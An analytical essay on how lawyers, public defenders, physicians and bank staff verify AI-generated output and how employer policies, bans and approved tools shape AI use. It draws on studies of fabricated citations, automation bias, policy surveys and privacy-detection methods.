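The lawyer can keep all 40 minutes by skipping the check, but doing so is a considerable risk. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked the roughly 8,000 citations they produced. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, fabricated 6.57% of its citations. At that rate, if the errors are independent, a draft with 12 citations has a 56% chance of containing at least one fake. Current models are probably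 better, but even a 1% error rate would put a fake in about one in nine such drafts.

Software can do part of the checking. Free Law Project's Citation Lookup takes a citation and opens the matching case, if there is one. Hicks warns that a match shows only that the case exists, so someone still has to read the case.

Liu and colleagues tested an AI agent that searches legal databases and the web before deciding whether a citation is sound. They planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and measured how many the agent found. Using GPT-5, the agent caught every non-existent case, 97.1% of citations that led to a different case from the one named, 84.0% of misrepresented cases and 82.6% of misquotations. It caught only 18.2% of wrong page references, mainly because free databases often leave out the official page numbers.

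These results suggest that a lawyer could leave the search for non-existent cases to software and spend her time on what the real cases say. She would still need to read those cases, because the agent missed about one in six misrepresented cases. The catch rates also leave out false alarms, which could take up much of the time saved. Still, the agent found more than ten citation errors that lawyers had made in briefs written before language models were in use, so checking by hand also misses errors.

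### Fabricated citations in court

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps the best-known list of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods. The list had about 712 cases in late 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

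Most of these cases involve people without a lawyer. In April 2026, when the list had 1,345 cases, Cheong and colleagues recorded 803 involving self-represented parties, 509 involving lawyers and 16 involving judges. By November, Hicks put the number of cases with licensed lawyers at more than 800. The proportions are similar in the United States alone, where Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 885 cases with self-represented parties and 587 with lawyers on 12 October.

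The number of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin credits better models, which is plausible, but some of the fall may disappear as late reports are added. The list grew by 832 cases between 29 May and 23 November, and the quarterly figures account for only about 640 of them. The rest are probably older decisions that people reported late, so the count for recent months is likely to rise too. American cases involving lawyers rose from 207 in all of 2025 to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

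None of these figures gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there were. If 2,000 decisions arose from 2 million such filings, courts caught a problem in one filing in 1,000. If there were only 200,000, it was one in 100.

The number of decisions is also a poor guide to the number of errors. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) includes a case only if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing, and usually only if it found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. It therefore omits fakes that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored. One decision may cover a dozen fakes, and a few decisions concern unconfirmed AI use. The count also depends on the threshold for inclusion. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 British cases in October by including suspected ones.

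Charlotin told Robert that he considers the number of cases fairly small and the problem less serious than the publicity suggests. He may be right about invented cases, which opponents and judges can look up. The list is much weaker evidence about real cases cited for points they don't support, because a court has to read those cases closely to notice the error.

A lawyer whose error comes to light may face a lighter penalty by being candid about it. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court imposed $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. Vaquill found similar remarks in other orders. Among the 158 American entries involving lawyers where Vaquill found a dollar figure above $1, the median was $3,000 and the highest was $110,204.

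### Errors in legal research

Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders*, report a test in which the public defender's office in New Jersey put 100 questions to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies. Experienced lawyers checked the answers systematically and found problems in 66% of them, even though the tool had access to a small set of relevant briefs. Some answers contained invented citations or referred to the wrong source, some missed the legal nuance, and others were incomplete, long-winded or irrelevant.

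Long-winded answers counted as problems, and the researchers do not say how common each kind of problem was, so the share of false answers may be lower than two-thirds. The test also covered only one product, and newer versions may do better. But the result shows that giving a model good sources doesn't guarantee a reliable answer. Specialist legal products have had the same weakness. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found errors in 17% to 33% of answers from research tools that look up documents before answering.

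The New Jersey office decided against using generated answers and worked with the researchers to build a search tool for its own past briefs. The tool returns the original paragraphs, and a language model writes only a short summary of each case to help defenders choose which briefs to open. A defender still has to judge whether an old argument fits the new case, but she starts from a colleague's writing and can read it in context. Of the paragraphs defenders assessed, they rated 66% relevant. Reading an irrelevant paragraph wastes a little time, which is less serious than the risk of an invented citation ending up in a brief.

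### Court rules on AI-assisted filings

New York's policy on AI-assisted filings, Part 161, applies to civil and criminal cases in all the state's courts (New York State Unified Court System, *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts*, 2026). Lawyers may use AI to prepare filings without disclosing it, but they remain fully responsible for accuracy (LexBlog, 2026).

The order includes a model rule that individual judges may adopt. It requires anyone who uses AI to understand what the tool can and cannot do, "carefully review" the filing and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. By signing, the filer certifies that the review took place, and the court may impose sanctions if it did not. The model rule also covers people without lawyers, who may have no subscription to a legal database. An older rule already makes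 everyone who signs a filing responsible for it, whether or not the judge has adopted the model rule.

Courts differ in what they require of filers. UNC Law Library quotes a rule from another state that requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Vaquill notes that the federal appeals court in *Fletcher* considered requiring every filer to certify AI use and decided against it.

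A certificate gives the court someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't improve the review. A lawyer who reads a draft twice for plausibility could sign in good faith and still file an invented case. Williams makes a similar criticism and cites *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, where a lawyer filed invented material even though the firm's written policy required independent verification. New York's courts are stricter with their own judges and staff, and consider general-purpose AI tools unsuitable for their legal research and writing.

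### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Clinicians have no public list of AI errors like Charlotin's, but researchers can deliberately give doctors wrong advice and see whether they notice. These experiments test for automation bias, which *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* defines as "the uncritical acceptance of automated output".

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of doctors trained in AI, which ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to Patel's summary in a newsletter, each doctor worked through six diagnostic cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's suggestions. One group received suggestions without errors. For the other group, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

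Doctors who received the faulty suggestions averaged 73.3% diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% in the other group. The difference is 11.6 percentage points, but Patel reports a reduction of 14, presumably after statistical adjustment. For the diagnosis that doctors ranked first, the gap was 18.3 points.

Only half the cases contained errors, so the average understates the effect of wrong advice. If these doctors matched the other group on the three cases without errors, their accuracy on the other three was about 23 points lower. That is a large effect for doctors who had trained in AI and could reject the tool's suggestions.

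Both groups had AI, so the trial compares bad advice with good advice and does not show how either group would have done alone. Patel nevertheless describes the result as a reduction caused by exposure to AI. Some of the gap may come from good advice helping the group that received it. The trial also included no doctors without AI training, so the training may have helped even though it did not prevent the errors. Real assistants are unlikely to be wrong in half of all cases. Fewer errors would harm fewer patients, but could also make doctors less watchful.

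A diagnosis is harder to check than a citation because no single document confirms it. A physician can check individual facts, such as a drug interaction, against a reference, but she has to work through the case again to test the conclusion. One way to do this is to write down her own diagnosis before she looks at the assistant's. This adds little work, since she has to think about the patient anyway, and if the two diagnoses differ, she knows where to look more closely. If she reads the assistant's diagnosis first, she may find reasons to agree with it.

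### How much checking is enough

All 17 public defence professionals interviewed by Cheong and colleagues wanted a human to verify AI output. Several said they would use AI for a first pass through video evidence and still watch the recordings themselves. One wanted regulation to require human checks, because lawyers short of time would be tempted to accept the output without checking it. The strongest reason to check everything is that a rule with exceptions is easy to bend, and the person deciding whether an exception applies is usually in a hurry.

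Cheong and colleagues disagree with a blanket rule and argue that the effort spent on checking should depend on the task and on which errors the lawyer can tolerate. They point out that checking the citations in a motion might take two hours, while checking whether an AI tool flagged the right events in 200 hours of video would take far longer. A defender who has to watch all the video gains almost nothing from the tool.

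Formal Opinion 512 takes a similar position on tools that a lawyer has good reason to trust, but Williams objects that lawyers rarely have such a reason. A tool that summarises short documents well may fail on long ones, and a model can change while keeping the same name, so last month's experience may not apply.

This objection is convincing for court filings. Someone should trace every citation in a brief, because the list is short, the court expects it and a single fake can damage the client. The case for checking everything is weaker for video. The defenders said they frequently can't get through all their evidence, so without a tool, often nobody watches most of the video. A tool that finds most of the important moments is an improvement, even if it misses some.

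The defender can also check what the tool found much faster than what it missed. If it flags 30 clips and each takes two minutes to watch, she needs an hour. Looking for missed events takes far longer. If she watches a random 10 of the 200 hours, she will probably notice if the tool constantly misses things, but she has only a 5% chance of seeing the one short moment that would clear her client. She should never tell a court or a client that the footage contains nothing useful just because the tool found nothing. Where the police report or the client's account points to a particular time, she should watch that part in full.

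The emergency physician can divide her effort in the same way. She should check the drug, dose, follow-up date and warning signs in Mr Reyes's discharge instructions against his chart and a reliable reference, which takes a minute or two. She only needs to read the sentence telling him to rest and drink plenty of water.

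## How institutional policy shapes what professionals do

An employer can try to steer how its staff use AI assistants or leave the decisions to them. The emergency physician's hospital could ban public chatbots, buy her a better one, forbid patient details in prompts, make her take a course or block the websites. If it does nothing, she has to work out for herself how privacy law and the hospital's older rules apply.

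| Policy | What the employer does | Behaviour it hopes to change | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Issues no rule about AI | None | Staff conclude that no rule applies |
| Ban | Forbids AI assistants for work | Whether staff use one at all | Staff use their own devices |
| List of approved tools | Permits named tools for stated work | Which tool staff choose | The listed tools don't do the job |
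| Rule by class of data | Permits AI but keeps out, say, client information | What staff type | Staff misjudge what belongs to the class |
| Required training | Makes staff take a course before they get access | What staff know and notice | The course skips the decisions they face |
| Technical controls | Blocks sites, filters prompts or logs use | What staff are able to do | The controls don't reach personal phones |

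Employers often combine these measures. A ban is only an instruction, so a hospital that wants to enforce it also needs to block the AI sites. A list of approved tools usually needs a rule about which data staff may put into them.

Rules based on the type of data are the most demanding for staff, because the person typing has to classify it. A physician can easily check whether a tool is on the hospital's list, but it is harder for her to decide whether "a bus driver in his forties" still counts as patient information.

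### How many employers have a policy, and who knows about it

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a representative Danish survey of employers' policies, which covered about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in November and December 2024. The survey focused on 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, including accountants, financial advisers and legal professionals but no clinicians. About 43% of employers explicitly encouraged the use of chatbots, 21% allowed it and 6% prohibited it. The remaining 30% or so presumably had no policy, or none that their staff knew of. Bans remained in some occupations that handle sensitive data or depend on factual accuracy, such as financial advice and law.

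Employers in British general practice were much more often silent about AI use. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* reports a survey of 1,005 GPs in January 2025, of whom a quarter used generative AI clinically. Only 3% said their employer had prohibited it, 85% said their employer had not encouraged it, and 95% had received no professional training in it. Even if every GP under a ban had ignored it, they would make up only about 30 of the 249 users, so at least seven in eight users were not breaking a ban, although some may have broken confidentiality rules. More than a quarter of the users had asked for a differential diagnosis, so employers were leaving some serious clinical decisions unregulated.

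The sample came from members of one website for doctors, who may not be typical. A related paper, *General practitioners’ opinions of generative artificial intelligence in the UK*, adds that without a comprehensive policy it is unclear which uses employers have authorised, and that some respondents may have concealed their use of AI.

A policy also cannot guide people who don't know it exists. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Training*, a survey of American medical students and residents, 92% did not know or were unsure whether their medical school had an AI policy, and 94% said the same of the health system where they practised. Only 49 of 347 eligible trainees replied, 36 of them students, so these percentages are rough.

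Few experienced clinicians rate their institutions' AI governance highly either. Weatherhead and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the publisher Elsevier, in which only 29% of 2,206 clinicians in 109 countries rated their institution as performing well on it. The other 71% may include people who were neutral or did not know. Low ratings are also hard to interpret, because one clinician might object to a lack of rules and another to a ban on a tool she likes.

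AI use at banks seems to be growing faster than AI governance. Pricop (2026) reports in *Peste 60% dintre angajații băncilor folosesc inteligența artificială* that more than 60% of bank employees used AI at least weekly in 2026, up from about 30% a year earlier. Only 13% of the banks analysed had reached an "optimised" level of AI governance. The others may well have had policies, but any written for the previous year's level of use could already be out of date.

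### A survey of 224 ChatGPT users

*Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people whose employers have an AI policy know more about what happens to their prompts. Although the paper was published in August 2026, its data date from about the start of 2024, when ChatGPT's enterprise plan was five months old and its team plan less than a month old. The researchers did not record which version participants used.

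The researchers recruited 224 people by email and through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. All worked in Europe and already used ChatGPT at work. A third worked in IT, and more than three-quarters were under 35. Only 12 worked in finance and banking and 14 in health care and pharmaceuticals, while law had no separate category. The survey is therefore weak evidence about clinicians and finance staff, and even weaker evidence about lawyers.

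Participants ticked every restriction their employer placed on ChatGPT. While 121 reported no policy or knew of none, 103 reported at least one restriction. Of those 103, 47 had to de-identify what they entered, 43 could not enter personal information, and 41 could use ChatGPT only with documents up to a certain level of confidentiality. Another 36 faced limits on sharing the output, 33 worked where only certain departments or people had access, and only 12 had to take training first. The questionnaire had no option for an outright ban and did not distinguish employers that deliberately allowed free use from those that had never considered the matter.

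The researchers then gave participants 11 statements about how ChatGPT collects, stores and shares data, based on OpenAI's published policies. Participants could answer "true", "wrong" or "unsure", and "unsure" counted as incorrect. The average score was 36%, or about four correct answers, whereas guessing "true" or "wrong" at random would average 50%. According to Nirschl and colleagues, 90% wrongly believed that OpenAI guarantees to anonymise personal information, and 84% that it promises to secure online communication channels. These percentages may include people who answered "unsure".

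The test partly measures whether people know the wording of a privacy policy, so a lawyer could be wrong about communication channels and still never disclose a client's name. But an employee who believes that OpenAI will anonymise a file has a bad reason to feel safe uploading it.

Participants with a policy averaged 39% on a test of 11 statements, and those without one averaged 34%, a difference of about half a correct answer.

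The researchers used a path model, a set of regressions fitted together, to see how policies, knowledge, privacy concerns and use were related. The table gives the standardised coefficients, where 0 means no association and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

| Association | Everyone (224) | No known policy (121) | Policy (103) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and test score | 0.15 | – | – |
| Policy and number of different uses | 0.23 | – | – |
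| Privacy concern and frequency of use | −0.14 | −0.23 | None detected |
| Privacy concern and number of different uses | −0.17 | −0.26 | None detected |
| Test score and frequency of use | None detected | 0.20 | None detected |
| Test score and number of different uses | None detected | 0.15 (borderline) | None detected |

These associations are small. A coefficient of 0.15 means that having a policy accounts for roughly 2% of the variation in test scores. People with a policy used ChatGPT for 3.3 kinds of task on average, compared with 2.7 for people without one. They did not use it more often (the correlation was −0.03), so the paper's data do not support its conclusion that policies encourage frequent use.

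Nirschl and colleagues infer from the last two columns that people without a policy rely on their own knowledge and worries, and that these matter less when there is a policy. This is plausible and fits what one lawyer told Hu and colleagues, that without specific guidelines her use of AI was her own affair. However, a rough calculation from the published correlations suggests that chance could produce differences this large between groups this small. The main model also missed four of the five thresholds for good fit the researchers had set, some narrowly, so the coefficients are approximate.

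The researchers also compared rules about who may use ChatGPT with rules about how people may use it. They found no clear difference in how often people used it or for how many purposes, and concluded that having a policy matters more than what is in it, but the data can't support that conclusion. The comparison involved only 103 people, who reported about two rules each, so it could easily have missed a real difference. It also grouped required training with restricting access to certain departments, although an employer would use these for different reasons. Most importantly, the researchers didn't measure whether participants' prompts contained confidential information, which is what most of these rules are about.

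### Whether policies teach staff anything

People with a policy may have scored higher because the policy taught them something. Or employers that care about privacy may both write policies and hire careful people, who would have scored well anyway. Nirschl and colleagues acknowledge this second possibility but still describe the policies' impact as clear.

The third explanation concerns how the survey measured policies. Suppose two analysts work at the same bank under the same AI policy, and only one of them has read it. The survey would put the one who read it in the group with a policy and the other in the group without one. People who read policies have probably also read more about ChatGPT's data handling, so the bank's policy would appear to improve knowledge even if nobody had learned anything from it.

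The link with the number of uses could also arise because employers have more reason to write rules once their staff use ChatGPT for many tasks. A single survey can't separate these explanations. Researchers would have to test the same employees before and after a policy took effect, ideally alongside similar employees whose employer had not changed its rules.

Humlum and Vestergaard's survey has some protection against these problems. They repeated their analysis using coworkers' reports of the employer's policy and found much the same results, so one attentive employee's answers can't explain them. Firms' age, size, productivity and similar characteristics explained only 1.3% of the variation in whether employers in the same occupation encouraged chatbot use. The policies are therefore less likely to merely reflect differences between firms, although these measures would not capture an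 employer's attitude to risk.

In the survey, chatbot use rose steeply with the employer's support. Where the employer gave no encouragement, tool or training, 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work at least once. The share was 57% where the employer provided only an enterprise chatbot, 69% where it provided only training, and 76% where it only encouraged use. With all three, the share was 93%, and 28% of workers used a chatbot daily, compared with 7% where there was no support.

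None of these figures shows whether people used chatbots safely. The closest evidence is that trained workers were especially likely to report new tasks in AI ethics and compliance. Workers who were trained but not encouraged to use chatbots also reported smaller benefits, such as less time saved, and Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that employers may offer such training mainly to prevent misuse. Training may therefore make people more careful, but its link with compliance tasks could also arise because employers train the people they are about to give compliance work.

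### Rules that staff can and can't follow

Hu and colleagues interviewed a financial analyst whose firm banned uploads but gave her no guidance about chat windows. She needed a rule about disclosure itself, such as one that bars staff from giving customers' data to any outside service the firm has not approved, whether they upload it, type it or say it aloud. Such a rule might also have helped the ten other participants who could not apply existing rules to chatbots.

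Seven participants lacked adequate compliance training, and some who had attended a course still had not learned what they needed, so an employer that only counts attendance could overestimate how well its staff are trained. An auditor said her course covered basic tasks but did not explain "what can be used, what cannot be used". The lawyer mentioned earlier had attended a company seminar on what generative AI is and how to search with it. She relied on the news to learn about the dangers, including the case of a lawyer who had used invented information in a lawsuit.

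The lawyer also said that her colleagues behave very differently from one another without a rule. Some don't much care what they enter, while others refuse to use AI at all because it might leak secrets. Having no rule can therefore lead to too little use as well as too much, and an overcautious lawyer's clients may pay for hours that a safe tool could have saved.

An actuary in the same study said he refuses to process work on any software that his company has not permitted or his client has not specified, "no matter how awesome that software is". A list of approved tools makes the decision easier because he doesn't need to know where a prompt goes or how long the provider keeps it. He was describing his own habits, though, and nobody checked them.

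The public defenders Cheong and colleagues interviewed worked under very different rules on AI. One participant's office told staff to avoid AI "outside of Lexis or Westlaw", the two main commercial legal databases. Other offices had no formal rules and gave only broad warnings. Private lawyers who take on public defence cases part-time are not bound by an office's policy, even though their clients' secrets are just as sensitive.

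A short list of approved tools is easy to follow only if staff can get the tools on it. One private lawyer could not afford Westlaw and relied on a free database from her state bar. For her, a rule that allowed only Lexis and Westlaw would be a ban in practice. A defender at a public agency said every new technology there has to go through a slow process of testing and funding approval.

Professionals can also mistake approval of a tool for a guarantee of its accuracy. One participant said that the AI features in both databases often cite real cases for principles that those cases do not support. An office that permits only these two databases may have dealt with much of its confidentiality problem, but its lawyers still have to read the cases the tools cite.

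Some judges also issue orders on disclosing the use of generative AI. One participant called these orders "vague and unenforceable" because people disagree about whether "generative AI" includes automatic spelling correction. Another said many of the courses lawyers take to keep their licences are unhelpful because they focus on pitfalls and neglect good practice. Such a course might warn against citing invented cases without explaining which tools lawyers may use for confidential files.

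### What happened when employers changed their rules

The best evidence of a policy's effect would be a record of what staff entered into which tools before and after it changed. Published accounts of law firms, banks and hospitals contain only fragments of such a record.

Hill Dickinson, an international law firm with more than a thousand employees, adopted an AI policy in September 2024. The policy allowed only approved uses, banned uploading client information and required staff to check the answers, according to the Law Gazette. In early 2025 the firm checked its network logs and found more than 32,000 hits on ChatGPT in seven days, along with about 3,000 on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. BBC News' *Law firm restricts AI after 'significant' staff use* reports that much of this use did not comply with the policy. The firm then blocked general access to several tools and made staff request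 it.

The case suggests that a written policy achieves little by itself. The number of hits doesn't show how many people broke the rules, because one person can generate many in a single session. Legal Futures' *Law firm plays down BBC story on restricting AI use* reports that the logs also showed staff uploading files, but the firm said none were client files. Figures for the weeks after the block would be more informative, especially if they covered the tools the firm was then adding. According to ATL FM News, the British data protection regulator responded that firms should not discourage AI, and should offer staff tools that meet the firms' policies and legal obligations.

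JPMorgan Chase is the best-known example of a bank that went from restricting AI to approving an assistant. It restricted ChatGPT in 2023 and about 18 months later released its own assistant, LLM Suite, which uses technology from ChatGPT's developer, according to NBC Bay Area's *Why companies including JPMorgan and Walmart are opting for internal gen AI*. JPMorganChase (2025) says that 200,000 employees had joined within eight months, partly because staff had asked for such a tool. By December 2025, the bank said that more than 60% of its employees actively used its internal AI tools, according to HR Grapevine's *JP Morgan says 60% of workers use AI voluntarily* (2025).

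These figures show that many bank staff will use an approved assistant, but not whether staff stopped using unapproved ones, because the bank's published figures count only its own tools. An analyst might use LLM Suite all day and still ask a public chatbot on her phone a question she'd rather her employer didn't see.

The bank still blocks some AI use. Crosman (2026), in *JPMorganChase blocks Hong Kong staff from using Claude*, reports that the bank imposed this block in June, two months after Goldman Sachs made a similar move. Such a block may have nothing to do with how staff behave, since AI companies also limit where customers can use their products. But it still forbids employees from using a tool that their colleagues abroad may use.

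Nirschl and colleagues mention that Australian hospitals banned ChatGPT in 2023 after medical staff entered patient data into it to write clinical reports. Judging whether the ban worked would require knowing how many staff had been doing this and how many continued on their own phones after the ban.

In the Danish surveys, the share of workers who had used ChatGPT for work rose from 39.8% in late 2023 to 49.1% in late 2024 (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, an earlier version of the same research). Employers introduced most of their chatbot initiatives between those dates. Approved assistants evidently did not reduce overall use of ChatGPT, but this doesn't prove that they failed. ChatGPT was becoming more popular anyway, and some workers may have counted in-house assistants as ChatGPT, since many are lightly modified versions of it.

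Firms can't expect their regulator to decide whether staff may use AI assistants. An American brokerage, for example, can meet FINRA's existing rules by banning assistants or by supervising their use, though supervising is harder.

### Bans compared with approved tools

A ban on chatbots spares staff from making judgements they are badly placed to make. Weatherhead and colleagues found that a series of harmless-looking details can gradually single out a patient, and clinicians have no tool that tells them when this has happened. A ban also costs little and takes effect at once, which matters to a small hospital that has no contract with an AI provider. The hospital can reverse a ban later, unlike the disclosure of a patient's history.

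Many people seem to obey bans. In the 2025 version of their paper, Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot use under a ban was about a third of the usual rate. The effect may be even larger, because they asked whether people had ever used a chatbot for work, and some may have done so before the ban.

Gillespie and colleagues found more rule-breaking under a ban (67%) than under a policy that guides use (56%), but they counted only employees who used AI at work. If fewer people use AI under a ban, fewer could break rules overall, even with a higher rate of rule-breaking among users. For example, if 47 of every 100 workers use a chatbot without a ban (the Danish figure for workplaces that don't encourage it) and 16 do so under a ban, the two percentages give about 26 rule-breakers per 100 workers under a guiding policy and 11 under a ban. These numbers are only illustrative, because the Danish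 survey and Gillespie's covered different countries and asked different questions.

The main objection to bans is that the remaining use moves to places where the employer can't see it. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whose employers had banned generative AI completely. Three used it anyway on personal laptops, and one person, to whom other employees sometimes report, had "turned a blind eye" to colleagues' use. Software is not a regulated profession like medicine, and these participants had an unusually strong reason to use AI, because without it they risked falling behind sighted colleagues. A hospital with a ban would need to consider staff in the same position.

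Staff also obey bans unevenly. In the Danish data, far fewer people used chatbots under a ban, but the gap in use between men and women was still about 80% of its normal size. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a Norwegian experiment in which male students were more willing than female students to keep using AI after an explicit ban. People who ignore a ban gain an advantage at work over those who obey it, and those who obey may come to resent this.

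Nirschl and colleagues think that blocking ChatGPT is ineffective because staff will switch to a rival tool. Their survey can't test this, as everyone in it was using ChatGPT. An employer can block rival tools too, but it has to keep finding them, and Rader and Brownstein observe that even well-resourced hospitals struggle to keep up with new tools.

Physicians still have discharge instructions to write when a hospital bans chatbots, so the demand for AI tools remains. If the hospital supplies an approved tool under a suitable contract, a physician can lawfully enter the same patient history that would have been a breach in a public chatbot, and the hospital has a log if something goes wrong. Rader and Brownstein expect shadow AI to become less attractive as approved tools meet clinicians' needs, provided that hospitals also earn the trust of staff and patients.

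The drawback of approving a tool is that people will use AI much more. For example, a hospital's staff might send 50 prompts a week to public chatbots under a ban. After the hospital buys an assistant, they might send 10 to public chatbots and 2,000 to the approved one. There would be far fewer unlawful disclosures, but about 40 times as many answers to check. An employer that buys an assistant to protect confidentiality therefore also needs to plan for the extra checking.

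For an employer that can get a suitable contract, approving a tool and blocking the others seems better than banning AI entirely. This judgment rests mostly on reasoning about what staff need, because there is no figure for how much unapproved use falls, which is the crucial measure. A ban is easier to defend where no safe tool is available, or for material that no contract would cover, such as evidence under a protective order that forbids any use of AI.

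Existing data support the predictions that AI use is lower where institutions ban it and higher where they provide approved tools. The prediction that approved tools replace unapproved ones is untested but fairly easy to test. A firm that already logs visits to public chatbots, as Hill Dickinson does, could give an approved assistant to half its departments in March and the rest in September. If visits fell faster in the first group between March and September, the assistant would be the likely reason, because a general change in chatbots' popularity would affect both groups.

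Network logs would miss AI use on personal phones, so the firm would also need to survey both groups anonymously. It would have to ask the same questions before and after a ban to find out whether the ban pushes people towards their phones. Training needs a different measure, because a course could improve the content of prompts without changing their number. With staff's agreement, a reviewer could examine a sample of prompts from before and after the course and count those that contain confidential details.

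## How an assistant could recognise a compliance boundary

A rule against entering client data works only if the person typing notices that the prompt contains some, and software could help them notice. In their shorter paper, Hu and colleagues recommend alerts that appear as a professional types and are tailored to their field and task. For example, when a lawyer enters details of a case, the assistant could highlight anything that might expose the client and link to the relevant ethics rule. The researchers drew this idea from their interviews and did not build or test it.

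A flag is a message from the assistant that the user is near a compliance boundary or has crossed one. The assistant can't tell from the prompt alone when to raise a flag. Suppose the emergency physician types, "Write plain-language discharge instructions for Daniel Reyes, 47, a bus driver who takes warfarin." This is lawful in a ChatGPT workspace that the hospital has approved for patient data under a business associate agreement with OpenAI, but it is an unauthorised disclosure if she sends it from a consumer account on her phone. A filter that checks only the text would treat both prompts the same and get one wrong.

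Zhao and Lin (2026) demonstrated this limit in *DEPUTYBENCH* while building a test for AI agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks in other software. The test cases come in pairs. In nearly every pair, the two requests are identical, and only a difference in the organisation's records makes one allowed and the other not. A simple text classifier trained on these cases was right half the time, no better than chance, and never got both cases in a pair right.

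| Information needed | In the physician's case | Where the assistant might find it |
|---|---|---|
| What the data are | A named patient's age, job and medication | The prompt and the rest of the conversation |
| Who the user is | A physician treating that patient | The hospital's sign-in system and staff rota |
| Which rules and contracts apply | HIPAA, the agreement with the provider and the hospital's AI policy | Account settings and the hospital's policy documents |
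| Whether consent exists | Not needed for treatment | Patient records or, for a lawyer, the client's file |
| Where the output will go | To Mr Reyes, and perhaps into his chart | Connected software, or the user |

The provider already has some of the information needed to tell whether an account is covered. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists the products that a business associate agreement can cover, such as ChatGPT for Healthcare, and no consumer plan is among them. But an assistant that relied on the plan's name and treated every enterprise account as safe would fail to flag some unlawful disclosures. According to Anthropic, its standard Claude Enterprise plan isn't covered until the account's primary owner switches on the HIPAA settings and accepts the agreement. The owner must also configure Claude Code and Claude Cowork separately if staff run them in local mode.

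It is harder for an assistant to establish whether a client has consented and where the text will go. The consent may be in a signed letter that the assistant can't access, and the physician may be the only person who knows whether a paragraph is for Mr Reyes or for a conference talk. The assistant could ask, but a user who wrongly believes her account is covered will give a wrong answer.

### Contextual integrity

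Most recent research on how AI systems should make these judgements uses contextual integrity, an idea that the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004. Under this idea, privacy depends on whether a flow of information fits the norms of its setting. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives an example: people accept that a physician sees their medical data, but would object if a bank's loan officer saw it.

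*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) sets out the five parts of such a flow. The physician is the sender, Mr Reyes is the subject, OpenAI is the recipient and his medical details are the type of information. The fifth part is the transmission principle, the condition under which the information may pass. When the physician switches from the hospital's workspace to her phone, only this condition changes. OpenAI still receives the details, but no longer under a contract that protects them.

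Ebead and colleagues also distinguish between needing information and being entitled to it. After an online purchase, the shop needs the buyer's address, and its delivery team is entitled to ask for it but its marketing team is not. The researchers simulated conversations in which one language model held private information and another asked for it. In the basic set-up, the holder always shared the information when it was needed and the asker was entitled to it, and never when neither was true. It made more mistakes when the information was needed but the wrong person asked than when the asker had a suitable job but no current need.

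These results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, an old model, so the pattern is more useful than the error rates. The physician writing a prompt on her phone needs Mr Reyes's details for good discharge instructions, but she is sending them to the wrong recipient. Because the need is real, both she and a model can easily miss where the details are going.

Contextual integrity is an imperfect guide to compliance because social norms and written rules can differ. Mr Reyes might object to any AI company receiving his history, even under a sound contract. An assistant that flagged every such objection would warn the physician about lawful acts. The framework also covers only flows of information. It doesn't help an assistant catch an invented case in a brief, which requires looking the case up, or a missing record, which requires knowing whether the firm archives the account.

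### Pattern matching and entity recognition

The simplest detectors look for identifiers. Pattern matching finds strings with a fixed form, such as the nine digits of an American social security number. Entity recognition uses a small language model to label each word as part of a name, a place, a date or none of these. The software then joins neighbouring words that have the same label, so "Daniel" and "Reyes" become one name. It compares the results with a list such as HIPAA's 18 identifiers.

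These methods are fast and need little computing power, so they can run on the physician's own computer. A check on the provider's servers comes too late to prevent a disclosure. But these methods often miss indirect identifiers and information that is confidential only because of its context. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) tested a detector that uses patterns and entity recognition, and then a language model. Before tuning, it found 85.0% of one class of sensitive values but only 36.0% of those whose sensitivity depended on context. Overall, it found 2,053 of 3,262, or about 63%.

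*RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 models on 200 documents from 11 fields. A model's score, which is 1 at best, rises as it hides more of the text that is always sensitive, such as passwords, and falls when it hides harmless text. The best small entity-recognition models scored 0.58, while large general models did best, at 0.71. On a subset of 48 documents, large models reached 0.81, slightly better than the 0.77 for the pooled choices of human volunteers.

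The most accurate detectors are large models that usually run on another company's servers, so using one to check a prompt can disclose the prompt to that company. An employer would therefore have to run the detector, like the assistant, on its own machines or under a suitable contract.

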